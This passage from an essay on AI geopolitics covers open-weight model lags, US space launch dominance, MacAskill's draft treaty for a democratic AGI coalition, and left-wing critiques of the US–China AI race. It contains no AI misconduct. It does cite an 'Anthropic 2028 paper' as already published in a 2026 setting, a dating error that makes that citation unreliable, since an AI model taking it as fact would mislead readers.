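Sytsma also tested whether the follower could stop the leader by restricting its hardware and slowing its research. The follower acted once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest version of this response prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one.

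At present, AI spreads quickly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best public closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, the top open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

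Both comparisons cover only published models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Competitors cannot train on the answers of a model without access to it. The American lead may therefore be longer than three months, although Chinese developers could have unreleased models too.

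A three-month lag would also matter more if progress sped up. In the growth example, the gap produced by a constant 15-year lag widened from 1.5-fold to sixfold as growth accelerated. If AI researchers did decades of work in a few months, foreign engineers without comparable AI might still be studying one product after several better ones had replaced it. Current lags are good evidence that diffusion limits a leader's advantage while progress is gradual, but weak evidence about what would happen in an intelligence explosion.

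### Space and nuclear weapons

Even an enormous economic lead could fade, because other countries would catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Davidson suggests a leader could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would have far more energy than everyone else. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of these resources.

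The United States might have a head start. In Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), a podcast episode from November, the two researchers discuss how SpaceX could give the country around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They consider whether the United States could then keep its rivals out of space. Rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites.

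Locking others out of space would be an aggressive act, unlike the peaceful growth that Davidson starts from. It could also remove the obstacle of nuclear deterrence, which his economic argument sets aside. The American economy is far larger than North Korea's, yet the United States has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. Sytsma likewise stresses that economic dominance does not by itself give a country the power to coerce others. Interceptors in orbit, such as those planned for the American missile defence system Golden Dome, might weaken a rival's deterrent. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to break nuclear deterrence but to refrain from using them. Other governments would have to trust that restraint, which is one reason the issue could become part of a wider US–China bargain.

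### A democratic coalition

Forethought's researchers describe several ways one government could end up deciding for everyone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which the first AGI project becomes a world government in practice. The project's board would decide which rules and values its AI followed. If superintelligence soon gave the project a decisive strategic advantage, the board's decisions would bind the whole world.

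The proposed remedy is to divide control of the project among a democratic coalition. The coalition would build superintelligence, which Katzke and Futerman want states to agree not to build. The arrangement would be temporary, because people could design a better one later with AI's help. Each country's share of the votes would be fixed, since a country might otherwise gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens. The shares would differ between countries, because equal shares would give each person in a small country far more influence than each American.

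In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill turns this into a draft treaty. He models it on Intelsat, the international satellite consortium founded in 1964. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join.

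The United States would hold 52% of the equity and votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. All the founders would have access to kill switches for the data centers. If technically possible, each would hold part of the encrypted model, so that the United States could not simply take it.

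The consent of the founders is a more important safeguard than the vote. The United States would have 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15%, for a total of 67%, just over two-thirds. Companies could buy equity but not vote. If they bought all of the 23% on offer and votes were divided in proportion to the remaining equity, the United States would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%, and could pass a major decision alone. The draft treaty's voting clause leaves out the founders' consent, which would need to be put back.

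MacAskill calls the choice of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". The nine founding countries have less than a tenth of the world's people. He defends the plan as perhaps the only feasible alternative to control by a single country, because the US government would be unlikely to accept a global democracy. He also expects coalition members to insist on checks against one another.

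Forethought gives further reasons for preferring the coalition to a global democracy. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people increases the number represented 100-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion increases it only about tenfold. This may fairly measure the diversity of views in government, but it obscures the more than 7 billion people who would have no say. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be good, compared with 31% in the likely member countries. Those answers are a much better reason to put constitutional limits on any world government than to exclude whole populations.

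Countries outside the project would need permission to train models above a threshold, initially 10²⁷ computing operations. In return, they would receive access to some of the project's AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

Both 2026 papers are tentative. *AGI and World Government* argues only that the prospect of world government makes these features more desirable. MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong, and his reservations include bureaucracy and the concentration of power in one project. Although several governments would share control, the plan would create the kind of monopoly that Hadshar and Davidson warned about in 2024. They asked what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks once it was powerful enough. The kill switches and divided model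 would partly protect the founders, but outsiders would have neither. The project's members would also decide which outsiders were in good standing, and a country that lost that status would lose the promise of sovereignty.

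## Left and AI-ethics critiques of AI supremacy

Critics on the left and in AI ethics, a field that studies how AI harms people today, are more concerned with the power that companies and governments already hold than with the possible future monopolies that worry Forethought's researchers. Many of them regard superintelligence as speculation. They ask who profits from a race even if nobody wins it, so their objections apply to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as much as to a Manhattan Project for AGI.

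### What companies gain from a race

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, warned in 2019 that talk of an "AI arms race" was spreading, and noted that most of it came from the technology industry and the US defence establishment. Its *US-China AI Race* (2023) argues that the arms race had since gone from an occasional talking point to a standard argument against antitrust and privacy laws and for public subsidy.

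The most specific evidence comes from antitrust. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, where he had written that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 an industry lobby whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that four competition bills threatened national security. Former senior defence officials made a similar case in a letter. Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations supported by or linked to large technology companies.

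Even if China is dangerous, protecting the largest American companies does not necessarily make the United States stronger. The AI Now Institute cites the 2021 order on competition, in which President Biden called for more competition at home as the answer to foreign monopolies. It also points out that Beijing was taking antitrust action against its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent. Those actions contradict the claim that China leaves its biggest companies alone, though they don't prove that break-ups are harmless, since Beijing may have cared more about control than growth.

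Washington planned a National AI Research Resource to give researchers subsidized computing power that otherwise only large companies could afford. AI Now warned that the government would end up renting this power from the same companies. It also argued that race advocates contradicted themselves by praising free enterprise while wanting Washington to direct industry much as they accused Beijing of doing. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, similarly argues that the Action Plan brings federal policy "closer to the Chinese model".

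*The Great AI Grift* (Glickman, Kak and Myers West, 2026), an article for *The Nation*, is AI Now's bluntest version of the argument. Kak and Myers West direct AI Now, and Glickman teaches at Stony Brook University. The three write that the logic of an arms race makes any restraint on companies look "plainly unpatriotic", like blocking the Apollo programme. They also write that promoting national monopolies has often failed to make countries more competitive or to create lasting jobs.

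This argument's effect on policy is hard to measure. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", and the governor vetoed the bill. But the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* quotes eight Democratic members of Congress who opposed the bill over its effect on "the innovation economy of California", so the industry might have won on local economic grounds alone. The Trump administration also continued antitrust cases against Google and Meta while promising to win the race, so an appeal to national security does not always protect a company.

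### Why some companies want confrontation

AI Now mostly treats the large technology companies as if they had the same interests, although they disagree about China. Nvidia, for example, wants to sell chips there, and Anthropic wants to stop those sales. The political economist Nick Srnicek explains such disagreements in *Silicon Empires*, a book about the alliances between technology companies and states.

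Srnicek begins with how each company makes money, according to a review in Public Seminar. Amazon rents out computing infrastructure to as many customers as possible, while OpenAI tries to attract a mass market with the most advanced models. Nvidia and Amazon gain from selling infrastructure worldwide, so they favour open trade and diplomacy. Start-ups such as OpenAI depend more on a nationalist vision of technology and want to restrict foreign access to the same infrastructure. Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, has a direct commercial interest in conflict.

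Srnicek attributes reversals in US chip export policy to competition between groups of companies for the state's support. The second Trump administration, for example, banned exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and then allowed them. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied the president to drop the ban.

Commercial interest explains less about individual beliefs. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* cites Amodei's warning in 2017, before he co-founded Anthropic, that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". His later support for beating China suits Anthropic's business, but AI had also become far more powerful by then. Anthropic also risked its Pentagon business to keep limits on how the military could use Claude, which a company interested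 only in defence contracts would not have done.

Srnicek uses "silicon empire" to mean an alliance between technology companies and a state. He describes the American one as right-wing, hostile to China and dependent on government help to secure land, energy and minerals. China has its own version, in which the state is more clearly in charge. In 2020, for example, the Chinese state blocked a $34 billion share offering by the financial technology company Ant Group. *Public Seminar*'s reviewer considers the American alliance fragile because companies and the state could still fall out.

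*Great Power Antinomies* uses "imperial" in an older sense, drawn from John A. Hobson, an English economist who argued at the start of the twentieth century that financiers promoted empire to find foreign outlets for their capital. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were together spending $320 billion in 2025, and the article argues that captive markets abroad could provide the demand this investment needs. Countries that bought American AI would rent access to it without learning to build their own. Once their infrastructure and defence systems relied on it, changing suppliers would be expensive. The article predicts that Chinese AI will create similar dependence.

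Open-weight models weaken this argument, because a country can keep using a model it has downloaded even if relations with the supplier break down. The best of these models trail the best public closed models by only a few months. Phenomenal World maintains that open weights do not remove the dependence, a claim that is more convincing for chips and data centers than for the models themselves.

The word "imperial" is also easier to justify when the buyer has little choice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Chinese officials responded by telling companies not to buy the H20 chip. China could refuse because it has a chip industry, which most poorer countries lack.

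### Imperialism as rivalry and as war

Marxist critics trace the race to capitalism. In *The AI arms race*, an article for the British journal *International Socialism*, Alexander starts with the enormous investment AI requires. American data centers used about 60 terawatt-hours of electricity a year until 2017 and 176 in 2023. Only very large companies, often with a state behind them, can afford to compete at this scale. Alexander argues that commercial competition between companies has therefore begun to merge with military competition between states.

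Alexander also draws on Marx's theory that labour is the source of all value. On this theory, replacing workers with machines eventually lowers profits throughout the economy, and war can restore them by destroying capital. She concludes that the American and Chinese ruling classes are both preparing for "the war of the future", so she does not treat the United States as the only aggressor.

Investment on this scale does favour large companies and draw in governments, even if Marx's theory of value is wrong, as most economists believe. But Alexander offers little evidence that falling profits led anyone in Washington or Beijing to prepare for war. She acknowledges that Nvidia lobbied successfully against a rule on chip exports, which shows that commercial interests can also work against confrontation.

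Sinha (2026) describes imperialism as the use of American and allied military power in the interests of monopoly companies in *Progress for Whom?*, an article in *People's Democracy*, the weekly paper of the Communist Party of India (Marxist). Sinha writes that Israel's Lavender system marked tens of thousands of Palestinian men as targets, with an acknowledged error rate of about 10%. He also writes that a Palantir system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* reports that Claude supported American operations in Iran.

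If Sinha's figures are right, AI is already helping powerful states dominate weaker ones, even without superintelligence. But Sinha never mentions China, so a race advocate could accept everything in the article and still believe that the world would be worse if China had the better military AI. Sinha does want to use AI for medicine, climate research and economic planning.

### Did lobbying create the race?

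A more direct challenge to race advocates is that China may not be racing to superintelligence. In April 2026, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, and three co-authors released *When the Chips Are Down*, a study of technology companies as "power brokers" in the supposed race. One co-author also wrote Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on the same research, so the two are not independent evidence.

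Transformer begins its history in 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". The chief executives of Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both companies won large defence contracts. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, even when arguing for looser copyright rules.

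This record shows that companies used the fear of China and often profited from it, but not that they created it. The Chinese plan was real, and many of the officials and think tanks behind Biden's chip controls were worried about AGI. Those controls also hurt parts of the industry. In The Cairo Review, the technology analyst Paul Triolo puts the cost of the resulting disruption at hundreds of billions of dollars. This harm fits Srnicek's picture of competing companies better than it fits the idea that the whole industry invented a race for its own benefit.

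Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's own, narrower conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They compare this story to past cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a related argument that the actual AGI race is mainly between American companies.

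Chinese policy considerably supports this view. The AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer, and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". A serious state project would require concentrating the country's computing power, which the government has not done. Investment is also much smaller than in the United States. The Chinese developer Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

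But China does compete for leadership in AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and a policy of military-civil fusion speeds the transfer of AI to the armed forces. The historian Niall Ferguson sees one barely controlled race between companies and another between the two superpowers (Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). Some on the left agree that the rivalry is real. *Eagle vs dragon*, published in the British communist paper Weekly Worker, argues that success will depend on how well each country integrates AI into its economy, which would make China's focus on adoption a way of competing.

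China's reasons for restraint also matter. Srnicek thinks Chinese companies concentrate on applications largely because they lack advanced chips. If so, Beijing might begin a race to superintelligence once it had enough chips, which is an argument for export controls. But if Beijing mainly wants economic growth, American talk of dominance could create the race Americans warn about. Transformer reports that when the Action Plan appeared, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules.

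The public evidence supports the view that China is competing with the United States over technology, markets and military uses of AI, but it gives little support to the claim that China is rushing to build superintelligence. The most urgent arguments for an American rush to superintelligence depend on that claim.

### Is there a short window for victory?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, questions the claim in Anthropic's 2028 paper that decisions in the next few years will settle who leads. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he jokes that AGI is "always two years away from being two years away" and recalls that in January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027.

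Ding's better argument is that an invention takes time to affect national power. He found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly by improving communications, transport and logistics, whereas Anthropic wrote that a government could field a new military AI capability in weeks. Ding also doubts that China would make better use of equally good models, because its businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, export controls may do more harm than good, since they give China time and reason to develop its own chips.

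Ding concedes that AI could spread faster than earlier technologies if it helps improve itself. But he cites an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to reorganise their jobs around supervising it. Ding asks how long it would take a whole army or economy to make such changes.

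A reader replied that Ding was too dismissive of very rapid progress. The OpenAI example can support either side, since it shows that organisations need time to adapt but also that AI can already do work that recently required a programmer. Better AI might also take over the cleaning up and some of the reorganisation. Ding's history is a good guide to AI that remains a tool for human organisations, but less so to AI that can run them.

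### Chinese repression

Advocates of the AI race could accept that companies exaggerate the threat and still ask who would restrain Beijing. AI Now acknowledges that Chinese state surveillance is well documented. It also points to China's growing body of data protection law, but laws that limit companies' use of personal data may not limit the police.

ChinAI has covered Chinese surveillance for years, and Ding thinks it is a "big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to repression spreading around the world. He quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who note that the existing internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran, and who see no more reason to expect Chinese infrastructure to make other governments authoritarian. This is some reassurance for democracies, but not for people in China or in autocracies that would buy better surveillance tools.

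The critics' best reply is that opposing American dominance does not mean endorsing China's. Alexander blames both ruling classes, and AI Now mentions Chinese workers and consumers who have protested against uses of technology such as facial recognition in residential areas. The United States could also refuse to sell chips or surveillance equipment to Chinese security agencies and still regulate its own companies, since an American privacy law would not help the police in Xinjiang.

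That reply does not address military power. If Beijing gained a decisive advantage, US antitrust law would not protect Taiwan. The critics would need to show that such an advantage is unlikely, as Ding tries to do, or support an agreement that restrains both countries.

### Critics who dismiss AGI

Many of these critics would answer that a decisive AI advantage is a fantasy. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of AGI skews debates about AI's social effects. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* contrasts people's actual suffering with a superintelligence that "remains theoretical". The linguist Emily Bender goes further, writing that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from its first use in the 1950s (Bender (2026)).

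AI's progress in 2026 has made this dismissal much harder to defend. Ding, a sceptic about timelines, calls Anthropic's Mythos model a "wake-up call" for computer security. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which AI was more persuasive than expert humans, and a *Nature* article arguing that AI already has human-level intelligence. Sinha cites a study in which 95% of companies' trials of generative AI produced no measurable return. But a company can fail to profit from a very capable system, so such figures are weak evidence of what AI can do.

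AI Now also argues that fears about future catastrophe distracted governments from present harms and brought them closer to the industry, which helped design official safety tests. SB 1047 fits this view poorly, because the bill grew out of concern about the most advanced models and much of the industry fought it hard.

The critique of corporate power does not depend on AGI being a myth, because who owns AI matters more as AI becomes more capable. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* describes the conflict over AI as "a fight about power, not progress".

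Rapid progress is a greater problem for the critics' remedies. Alexander and Sinha both put their hopes in organised workers, whose power comes largely from employers' need for their labour. AI that could do most jobs would weaken strikes for the same reason that robot soldiers would make coups easier. Critics who rely on organised labour therefore have their own reason to take AGI forecasts seriously, and to seek limits on AGI's owners while workers can still put pressure on them.
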